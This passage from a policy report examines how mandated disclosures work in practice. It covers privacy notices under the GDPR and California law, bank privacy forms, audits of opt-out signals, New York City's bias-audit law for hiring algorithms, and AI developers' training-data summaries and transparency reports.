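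Both firms registered before those charges, knowing they were under investigation. Their own risk of punishment had risen sharply, so their filings are weak evidence of how a lobbyist whom nobody was investigating would behave. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage but left civil enforcement in place. A change in registrations after her order would be hard to interpret, because the act has several exemptions and lobbyists decide for themselves whether one applies.

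## What have privacy notices become?

Companies write privacy notices to tell the public what personal data they collect and what they do with it, whereas universities and lobbyists file their reports with a government department. Privacy notices are easy to study because they are online and the Internet Archive keeps old copies, so researchers have compared tens of thousands of them. Researchers can also compare a notice with practice by loading the website and seeing which trackers it runs.

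### The rules, and the theory behind them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to explain in plain language who they are, why and on what legal basis they process personal data, and what rights users have over that data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

A federal law requires American banks to give customers a standard two-page form. California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents the right to stop companies from selling their data. Companies that sell data must put a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" on their homepage. California began enforcing the law in July 2020, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 added "or Share" to the link and created new rights. Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li, in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy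 Laws At Scale*, compared the GDPR with nine state laws and counted 34 items that at least one of them requires in a privacy policy.

California's law covers only companies that pass certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million. Outsiders usually can't see whether a company passes these thresholds. One crawl of nearly 500,000 English-language sites in 2020 found the required link on fewer than 10,000, but the missing links are mostly not evidence of violations, because the law does not cover most websites.

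The theory behind such laws in the United States is called notice and choice. Companies disclose their practices, users decide whether to accept them, and companies with bad practices lose customers. This works only if people read the notices, and few do. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy policies would cost American internet users time worth $781 billion a year.

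A privacy notice could still constrain a company even if ordinary people don't read it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company takes a risk when it breaks a specific promise in its notice. But a company that writes that it "may share information with partners" has made no promise it could break, so its lawyers have a reason to write vaguely.

### Longer after each new law

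Wagner collected 56,416 different English-language privacy policies, dating from 1996 to 2021, from about 5,000 mostly popular websites. The average policy roughly doubled in length over the last ten years of that period and quadrupled after 2000. Both the GDPR and California's privacy law led to significant increases in length.

Policies also became harder to read, especially when new laws arrived. Wagner measured this partly with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

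score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where scores above 60 count as plain English, the average privacy policy scored 37 in 2001, 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.78 syllables per word scores about 31, and cutting its sentences to 15 words would raise the score only to 41.

The readability formula is a crude guide to whether people understand a notice. California's link, "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", has 11 syllables in six words and scores 46, well short of plain English, though most people would understand it. The growth in the length of notices is better evidence that they have become less usable.

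Wagner concluded that the new laws had not substantially improved privacy and had produced more bloated policies describing more invasive practices. The second finding is hard to judge from the policies' text alone, because a company that starts disclosing a practice it used to hide will have a longer and more alarming policy even though its users are slightly better off.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared versions of 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the GDPR took effect. Word counts grew by 35% for sites popular in the EU and by 25% in a worldwide sample. The policies also covered more topics, and coverage of how long companies keep data improved by 52% in the EU sample and 31% worldwide.

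Specificity hardly improved overall. About 25% of the EU policies became more specific about what companies do with data, and about 23% became less so. Linden and colleagues think some companies covered more practices by describing each one more loosely. This fits the three-choice model, because a regulator can spot a missing topic more easily than a vague description.

### Sixty versions of six words

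California dictated the exact wording of its link, so compliance is unusually easy to measure. For *A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies*, Hosseini, Utz and colleagues (2024) repeatedly visited popular websites from a server in California. In autumn 2019, before the law took effect, none of the homepages they checked had the required link. The share of homepages with the exact wording was 0.6% in December 2019, 4.1% at the end of July 2020 and 8.8% in January 2023.

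Other companies used about 60 wordings. Most of the differences were trivial, such as abbreviating "information", adding "California" or writing everything in capitals. The most common alternative, "Do Not Sell My Info", came from a draft of the state's rules, which allowed it until December 2020. Few users would have misunderstood any of these. Visibility was probably a bigger problem. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to California's privacy regulator, cites research which found that nearly all the links were in the page footer and that 40% had too little contrast to meet a basic accessibility standard.

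Hosseini and colleagues concluded that companies widely adopted California's requirements only when the amendment arrived. They compared how often phrases for each legal right appeared in policies from different periods. Phrases for the right to opt out of sales appeared about 1.2 times as often in July 2020 as in the months before, and about 1.6 times as often in early 2023. Phrases for the two rights the amendment created increased more, to 3.3 and 4.8 times their earlier frequency. By comparison, the phrase "data portability", which names a GDPR right, became about 12 times as common after that law took effect.

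The comparison probably understates the original law's effect. California's law took effect in January 2020 but was not enforceable until July, and Hosseini and colleagues used policies from December 2019 to June 2020 as their "before" period. Many companies had probably updated their policies before that period ended. The share of homepages with the exact link had quadrupled by mid-January.

It is hard to tell how much enforcement influenced these changes. More than 45% of the policies that Linden and colleagues studied changed between March and July 2018, before regulators could have fined many companies under the GDPR. In California, the new rights appeared in policies in early 2023, although the state did not plan to enforce the amendment until July and a court delayed enforcement until at least March 2024. Companies may have expected enforcement, or their lawyers may revise the notice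 whenever the law changes. California announced its first settlement over ignored opt-outs, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022. Hosseini and colleagues have no data between February 2021 and January 2023, so they cannot show whether the increase came before or after the settlement.

Changing a notice takes little effort and anyone can see when one is outdated, which alone may explain why companies kept the text up to date. Hosseini and colleagues also blame poor guidance and recommend that regulators publish concrete examples, or even sample code. That would help companies that are confused, but they are unlikely to be confused about six words that the law spells out.

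### Is boilerplate always worse?

Switzerland brought its privacy law closer to the GDPR in September 2023. Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025), in *Automated Boilerplate*, collected privacy policies from the same websites about a week before the change and about a month after it. They used the language model GPT-5 to check each policy for seven items, including the company's contact details and the user's right to complain to a regulator. Its answers closely matched those of human annotators on most items, but were unreliable on the item about automated decision-making.

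Among 20,477 websites that mainly served Swiss visitors, the share with a privacy policy rose from 34% to 40%, and the average policy covered 65% of the items, up from 61%. Policies on a comparison group of EU sites barely changed, so the new Swiss law probably caused the improvement. The tool that collected the policies misses 9% to 22% of them, but even allowing for that, about half of the Swiss sites had none. Some of these sites may not handle personal data.

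Many small businesses create their privacy policies with a generator, which asks about their website and assembles a policy from ready-made clauses. About 18% of the policies on these Swiss sites named the generator that produced them. The share made with a generator is probably higher, because some owners must have deleted the name.

Policies that named a generator covered 73% of the items on average, and the rest covered 67%. The table includes all the sites in October 2023.

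| Source of the policy | Policies | Contact details | Right to complain | Average for all seven items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No generator named | 12,313 | 79% | 54% | 67% |
| SwissAnwalt | 657 | 93% | 46% | 57% |
| Datenschutzpartner | 337 | 99% | 100% | 84% |
| PrivacyBee | 222 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| eRecht24 | 156 | 6% | 6% | 45% |
| DGD | 121 | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The first row mixes hand-written policies with ones that owners copied from other sites or generated without giving credit. Owners who use a generator may also be more careful than those who do not. But small sites use generators most and tend to have less complete policies, so the 73% is better than it looks.

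The two weakest generators scored low for different reasons. SwissAnwalt left the box for its section on users' rights unticked because Swiss law did not require the section, so its low score isn't evidence of illegal policies. Of the policies that credited eRecht24, 92% contained the same sentence about users' rights, which left out the right to complain. Since at least 2022, the company had told website owners in its checklist to include that right, but the old sentence stayed on their websites.

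Boilerplate can be better than text each company writes itself when the right answer is the same for everyone. Every user has the same right to complain, and one lawyer can draft that clause better than 600 shopkeepers. In the three-choice model, a generator makes the standard parts of an accurate record almost as easy to produce as boilerplate, so quality can rise without more inspections. But one careless drafter can spread the same omission across hundreds of companies. Britain's privacy regulator offers a free generator, and a public template could similarly supply the standard parts of an AI safety framework.

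The Swiss results are much less informative about the parts of a notice that should differ between companies. About 99% of policies written without a generator and all of those written with one stated a purpose for using data, since almost any purpose counted. Nenadic and Rodriguez did not check whether the companies used the data as they described.

### AI companies' notices

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined privacy documents from 11 AI providers in five countries, including 74 versions of their policies up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, 54% more than the 2019 average for general software, but that baseline includes many obscure websites. Wagner's sample of mostly popular sites averaged 3,599 words in March 2019, so AI companies' policies are about as long as one would expect.

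They are also about as vague. In 2025, 75% of their sentences contained at least one hedging word such as "might" or "sometimes", compared with 72% in Wagner's policies from 2021. Some of the text seems to be borrowed boilerplate, since clauses about user feedback from xAI and Alibaba closely resemble one that Anthropic published earlier.

Several companies have loosened their wording over time. Mistral first said it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of public data, then changed this to "good practices". OpenAI replaced references to California's law with "local law", which lets one paragraph cover many states but makes it harder for Californians to find their rights.

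Tao and colleagues matched the companies' edits with 18 events. New products usually coincided with new text about data collection. Companies often changed their notices after action aimed at them specifically. OpenAI explained its legal basis and its use of data for training about a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Nearly three months after Ireland's regulator took X to court over training on users' posts, xAI added a European section. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had no visible effect, but it was mostly aimed at federal agencies.

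Tao and colleagues warn that an edit made soon after an event wasn't necessarily caused by it. OpenAI published 22 versions in a little over four years, about one every ten weeks, so almost any event would have an edit soon after it. The Italian case is more convincing because the new text addressed the regulator's specific complaints.

The most important claims in these policies are hard to test. In a survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, only 7% had opted out of letting companies train on their data. Those who opted out cannot see whether a company excluded their conversations from training. Website tracking is much easier to observe from outside.

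### Banks that say no and yes

The American bank form is a good attempt at a readable privacy notice. It has a fixed table of up to seven kinds of data sharing, with a yes or no for each, so a bank cannot fill the table with boilerplate. Its designers also tested the form on consumers.

Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, studied the websites of 2,073 of the largest American banks and found that 915 published the standard form and at least one other privacy policy. Of these, 505 (55%) answered "no" to some kind of marketing-related sharing on the form but described related sharing in another document.

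Many of these contradictions are probably legal. The form covers only personal information connected with financial services, and some of its questions are limited to sharing for another company's own marketing. A bank can therefore truthfully answer "no" and still let advertisers track visitors to its website. The answer is accurate in a narrow legal sense but misleads customers, and stricter enforcement of the form would not change that.

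Xian and colleagues found 115 banks with vaguer policies, which promised not to share information "except as permitted by law". Of these banks, 96 had answered "yes" to at least one kind of marketing-related sharing on the standard form.

Xian and colleagues found the clearest evidence of a gap on the banks' websites, 1,252 of which had cookies from known advertising companies. Only 184 of those banks (15%) mentioned marketing cookies in their policies. A cookie does not prove that a bank sold anyone's data, but the other banks had chosen to allow these cookies without telling visitors. Another 41 banks disclosed marketing cookies that the researchers did not find, perhaps because the banks' lawyers had allowed for every possibility.

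Banks complied better with old, specific requirements. Almost all provided the opt-outs that federal law requires, though 114 accepted them only by telephone and 43 only by post. But of the 45 banks that said they sold or shared data, as California defines those terms, 22 neither posted the required link nor honoured opt-out signals.

### Testing whether an opt-out works

An opt-out signal is a browser setting that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share their data. The main one is Global Privacy Control. California requires companies covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out request, so users do not have to find an opt-out link on every site.

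For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 11,708 sites in three rounds. They checked four of the records, such as cookies and short codes that advertising companies can read, that many sites use to store a user's choice to opt out. In December 2023, 44% of the sites that appeared to sell or share data and kept at least one of these records marked the user as opted out in all of them. The share was 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

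Among the sites that appeared to sell or share data, only about a third kept any of the four records, so the test confirmed an opt-out at roughly 15% of the whole group. The other sites may have respected the signal in a way the test could not detect, and the law may not have covered some of them. A site can also record an opt-out but still track the user.

Another audit looked at the tracking itself. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that the company webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address with the signal switched on, and that major platforms' trackers kept running in most cases. webXray sells its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it has an incentive to find them, but its result fits the academic one.

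Some failures are probably accidental. Zimmeck and colleagues explain that a web page loads its parts one after another, so an advertiser's code may collect data before the consent software loads and the site registers that the user has opted out. Different systems also store the choice in different places, so the advertiser's code may look in the wrong one. But the browser sends its opt-out signal with the first request for the page, so a site can avoid both problems by checking the signal immediately. A company that has not fixed this years after the rule took effect has little excuse.

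The chance of punishment was small when Hausladen and colleagues ran their test. Zimmeck and colleagues list five examples of California cases that involved the signal:

- Sephora, August 2022
- Healthline, a health information publisher, July 2025
- Tractor Supply, a retailer, September 2025
- Disney, February 2026
- PlayOn Sports, March 2026

The list has no case between Sephora and Healthline, a gap of almost three years that includes all three rounds of the test. These cases depend on whether the opt-out worked, so a company cannot defend itself with a well-written notice.

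The blog post *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* gives the settlements as $1.2 million for Sephora and $2.75 million for Disney. In April 2024, 1,946 of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues tested failed. If the five cases were the only ones and each cost $2 million, the expected penalty for a failing site was about

(5 ÷ 1,946) × $2,000,000 ≈ $5,100

over three and a half years, or about $1,500 a year. That is thousands of times the 16 cents that an employer risked by not filing an injury summary, but a popular site could easily earn more by tracking users who had opted out. The list may leave out some cases, which would raise the figure, and many violators were not among the sites in the test, which would lower it. The average also hides a large difference between companies, because a household name like Disney runs a much higher risk than an obscure site.

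Enforcement has become more active since the test. California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation in 2025, and the lawyers George and Dargan (2026) report in Reuters that more states now require companies to honour the signal. Hausladen and colleagues' software is public, so researchers could rerun the test on the same sites. If well over 45% of them now honour the signal, that would be good evidence that enforcement changed what companies do, especially if the share rose more among sites that California's law covers.

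## What did New York City's hiring-algorithm audit law produce?

New York City's law on hiring algorithms covers an employer only if its managers give enough weight to a computer's output, and outsiders cannot see how much they give. By contrast, a company's accountants can check whether it passes the thresholds in California's privacy law.

### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates for a job or promotion with software that scores, classifies or recommends them, unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, becoming the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

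The law covers a résumé scorer even if it only helps decide who gets an interview. It does not cover a tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with one.

The employer has to publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The auditor must not have helped make, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer still hires the auditor.

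The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. At $1,500 a day, a year of unlawful use would bring $547,500 in fines. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer can publish results that show severe bias and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### Inside an audit report

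An audit report consists mostly of tables of impact ratios. Suppose 300 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of each. The selection rate is 20% for women and 30% for men, so

impact ratio for women = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

The group with the highest rate always has a ratio of 1. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies use in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.67 ratio would be a warning sign but not proof of illegal discrimination, because the employer might show that the tool measures something the job requires.

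The auditor calculates ratios for up to 23 groups, made up of the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The auditor may leave out a group that accounts for less than 2% of the data.

Many tools produce a score and leave the decision to a person. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

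### A definition with a way out

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to decide what that meant. Under its final rule, an employer's use of a tool counts in only three cases:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
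- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The law does not cover an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 40% and experience 20%. If the employer moves one percentage point from the interview to the score, it needs an audit. Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same applicants and have different legal duties.

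The definition narrowed while DCWP was writing the rule. The September 2022 draft also covered employers that used a score to "modify" a conclusion. If a recruiter wanted to interview someone, saw a low score and moved the person to a reserve list, that would probably have counted under the draft. In December 2022, after comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups, DCWP deleted "or modify", so the recruiter's employer could argue that the score had not overruled anyone. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found signs in interviews and public comments that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

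DCWP's last revision, in 2023, instead broadened the technical half of the definition to cover more kinds of software. It dropped the condition that developers must have refined the model with training and testing data or a similar method. But this made little difference to an employer that could avoid the law by changing the weights, or by describing them differently.

### Searching 391 employers

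For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents as job seekers would, in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The sample of 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, represents professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant jobs.

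| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and some of what they found was ambiguous. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

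Wright and colleagues found no posted audit for 373 employers, but they could not conclude that any of them had broken the law. Each employer decides whether the rule applies to it and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. They coined the term null compliance for this situation. The term describes only what the public can know, since the employer itself is either complying or not. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, which have different legal consequences.

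| What may have happened | Is it a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
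| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | No, the rule allows this for notices |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place |

The 18 reports don't give a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish a report. Compliance would be 90% if 20 of them used a covered tool and 9% if 200 did. GAO could estimate the number of missing injury summaries from Census counts, but no agency records how much weight recruiters give to a score.

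Wright and colleagues also emailed the employers, and 26 completed a survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may be right, but the researchers could not check this from the survey. Two others supplied audits the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That may be a success for the law. But the law does not require audits of human screeners, and this employer's applicants are better off only if the people who now screen them are less biased than the software.

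### Which audits employers publish

Wright and colleagues found audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

An employer has a good reason not to post a bad audit. A posted ratio of 0.67 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine. The employer also loses little by staying silent, since job seekers cannot tell an employer with a bad audit from one with no tool. Part of the legal threat has probably weakened since 2023. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving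 Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. But that protection is still in the Civil Rights Act.

The published results look less favorable in a larger collection. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours gathering every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

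This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because one audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one that low. Employers publish some bad ratios, so withholding isn't universal, but neither study can measure how common it is.

### What the audits measured

Eleven auditors produced the 44 reports, and three of them accounted for more than half. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. The employer or the software vendor normally commissions the audit, and some vendors posted audits of their own products.

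The reports came as documents, slides and web pages with no standard layout, but some of their numbers were identical. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted DCI audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results. This can be legal, because the rule lets employers that use the same tool pool their data. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit may be learning mostly about the tool's effects at other companies.

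About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants to analyse. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real people, and they give no information about whether it is biased.

The audits had other visible defects. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Many auditors had left some groups out when choosing the highest rate. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. For 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the rule requires employers to publish.

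Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem, because many people do not state their race or sex. Some applicants' details were missing in 83% of the audits, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The rule requires the auditor to report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are unknown, a group's true selection rate lies between

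selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 60 ÷ 400 = 15%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. If the tool selected them all, the rate for women would be 160 ÷ 400 = 40%, which is higher than the rate for men. Under these bounds, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

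### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

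Even when DCWP read the documents, it noticed at most about 6% of the problems that another reader did. The 17 problems are potential violations, and some might not survive a legal challenge. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its procedures may explain most of the gap. The choice of companies was a more serious limitation. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not find an employer that had published nothing.

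For those employers, DCWP relied on complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of them. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Applicants rarely know how much a score influenced their rejection, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

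DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and consult the technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, one of the main bias auditors, which stands to gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

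In 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave the department more money and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. These developments suggest that employers should expect more scrutiny, but they do not show that more employers now comply. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still said that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

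### Counting documents

DCWP sometimes investigates without first receiving a complaint. In February 2026, it announced that it had inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them in a campaign against predatory practices (DCWP, 2026). It knew which agencies to contact because they were registered, but it has no equivalent list of employers that use hiring algorithms.

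More staff alone would not solve this. When a document required by Local Law 144 is missing, DCWP must still show that the employer used a tool and gave its output enough weight, which takes interviews, internal records or a demonstration of the software. An employer with a plausible memo saying its recruiters weigh the score equally with the interview has almost no chance of being fined, so a larger fine would hardly matter to it. Developers of AI models have similar discretion when they judge whether an incident is serious enough to report.

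Wright and colleagues propose that employers send their audits in a standard format to a single public repository. They also want the law to cover any system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however the employer uses the result. A regulator could then tell from the software contract whether the law applies, without having to reconstruct how managers made decisions. But some employers would have to audit tools that hardly affect anyone, and would lose a reason to rely on the tools less.

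The city could also copy OSHA's rule that employers must file an injury summary even if they had no injuries. It could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to score applicants, and why it considers any such tool exempt. Failing to file would then be a violation, which DCWP could detect by checking filings against a list of employers. A false "no" would be misreporting, which DCWP could check for by asking vendors to name their customers. OSHA's experience suggests that many employers would still not file at first, and that DCWP would need to check some of the answers.

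## What do model cards and training-data summaries say once the law requires them?

The largest developers publish the documents that newer AI laws require, though sometimes late. OpenAI cannot plausibly deny that it develops generative AI, whereas an employer in New York can argue that its hiring software falls outside the city's audit law. The main problem is that some of the documents contain very little.

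### From a research proposal to a legal duty

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, asking developers to describe a model's intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study that found cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Leading companies wrote long system cards, which also cover safety tests and the product around the model.

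Three laws now require parts of this documentation. Under SB 53, the developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, with details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all of this information counts as the report.

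The EU AI Act requires different documents for different readers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give some information to companies that build on the model. The public gets only the training-data summary, which follows a six-page template. California's AB 2013 lists 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their purpose and whether they contain personal information.

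| Document | Who can read it | Who enforces the duty | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 transparency report | Anyone | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| AB 2013 training-data summary | Anyone | No named agency, but probably the attorney general | $2,500 per violation |
| EU training-data summary | Anyone | The European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
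| EU technical documentation | Regulators, on request | The same | The same |

The AB 2013 penalty depends heavily on how a court would count violations. One violation per undocumented system would cost OpenAI less than a laptop, while one per Californian user would run to billions of dollars. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

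The AI Office is in a much stronger position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and require providers to fix problems. The Commission can also fine a provider or have its model withdrawn from the market. But under the Act's preamble, the office should monitor the copyright duties without assessing the training data work by work. The office can easily check that a summary exists and follows the template, so p is high for the large developers. Its routine checks on accuracy, which determine q, will probably be much weaker.

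### Summaries arrived just before enforcement

The EU's training-data summary became compulsory for new models on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish providers for not publishing one. Providers have until August 2027 to document older models. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none, although many major providers had released updated models. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

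The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Enforcement began that Sunday, 2 August. OpenAI has been punctual since then, and its summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated one day before the model's European release.

This looks like a response to expected enforcement, because the duty and the template had not changed. Some of the delay may have been innocent, since the Commission published the template only nine days before the duty began. But a Swiss public project, Apertus, had completed the same form by January.

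Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents they could find against 242 criteria. They gave each answer a full, half or zero mark and weighted the important ones more heavily. Apertus scored 93% for transparency. A Microsoft document scored 33%, partly because Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by saying it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The low grade may be unfair, because Microsoft had not labelled the document as its EU summary.

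The graders had no access to anyone's training data, so a developer could have earned full marks with invented details. The early publishers were also unusual, since most were small or open developers and one of them, Bria AI, said it trained only on licensed data.

### ".com, .org, and .net"

The EU template has made large companies reveal some facts about their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discloses that the company trained the model partly on physical texts it had acquired. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses that the company used more than a million hours of video, and it names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a source.

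Other fields are too coarse to be useful. Both companies ticked the top box for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), which could mean 11 trillion or 500 trillion. Anthropic answered yes when asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with copyright holders, while OpenAI avoided a plain answer by ticking "Other" and describing "broad partnerships". Perhaps its lawyers worried that a yes would help plaintiffs who argue that developers could have paid for their work.

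California's looser rule produced even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems in one short page. Shen and colleagues found that Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's was the most detailed and tried to cover every topic, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

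Smaller developers have done no better. AB 2013 requires developers to explain how their datasets further the system's purpose, and Inflection AI answered in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that they further its "public benefit mission". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the training-data documentation for a Thinking Machines Lab model had "almost nothing of interest in it". In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin predicts that other developers will base their disclosures on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, the first vague answers could become the accepted standard.

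The table compares three real answers with examples of informative ones. The details in the last column are invented.

| Topic | What the company wrote | A specific answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
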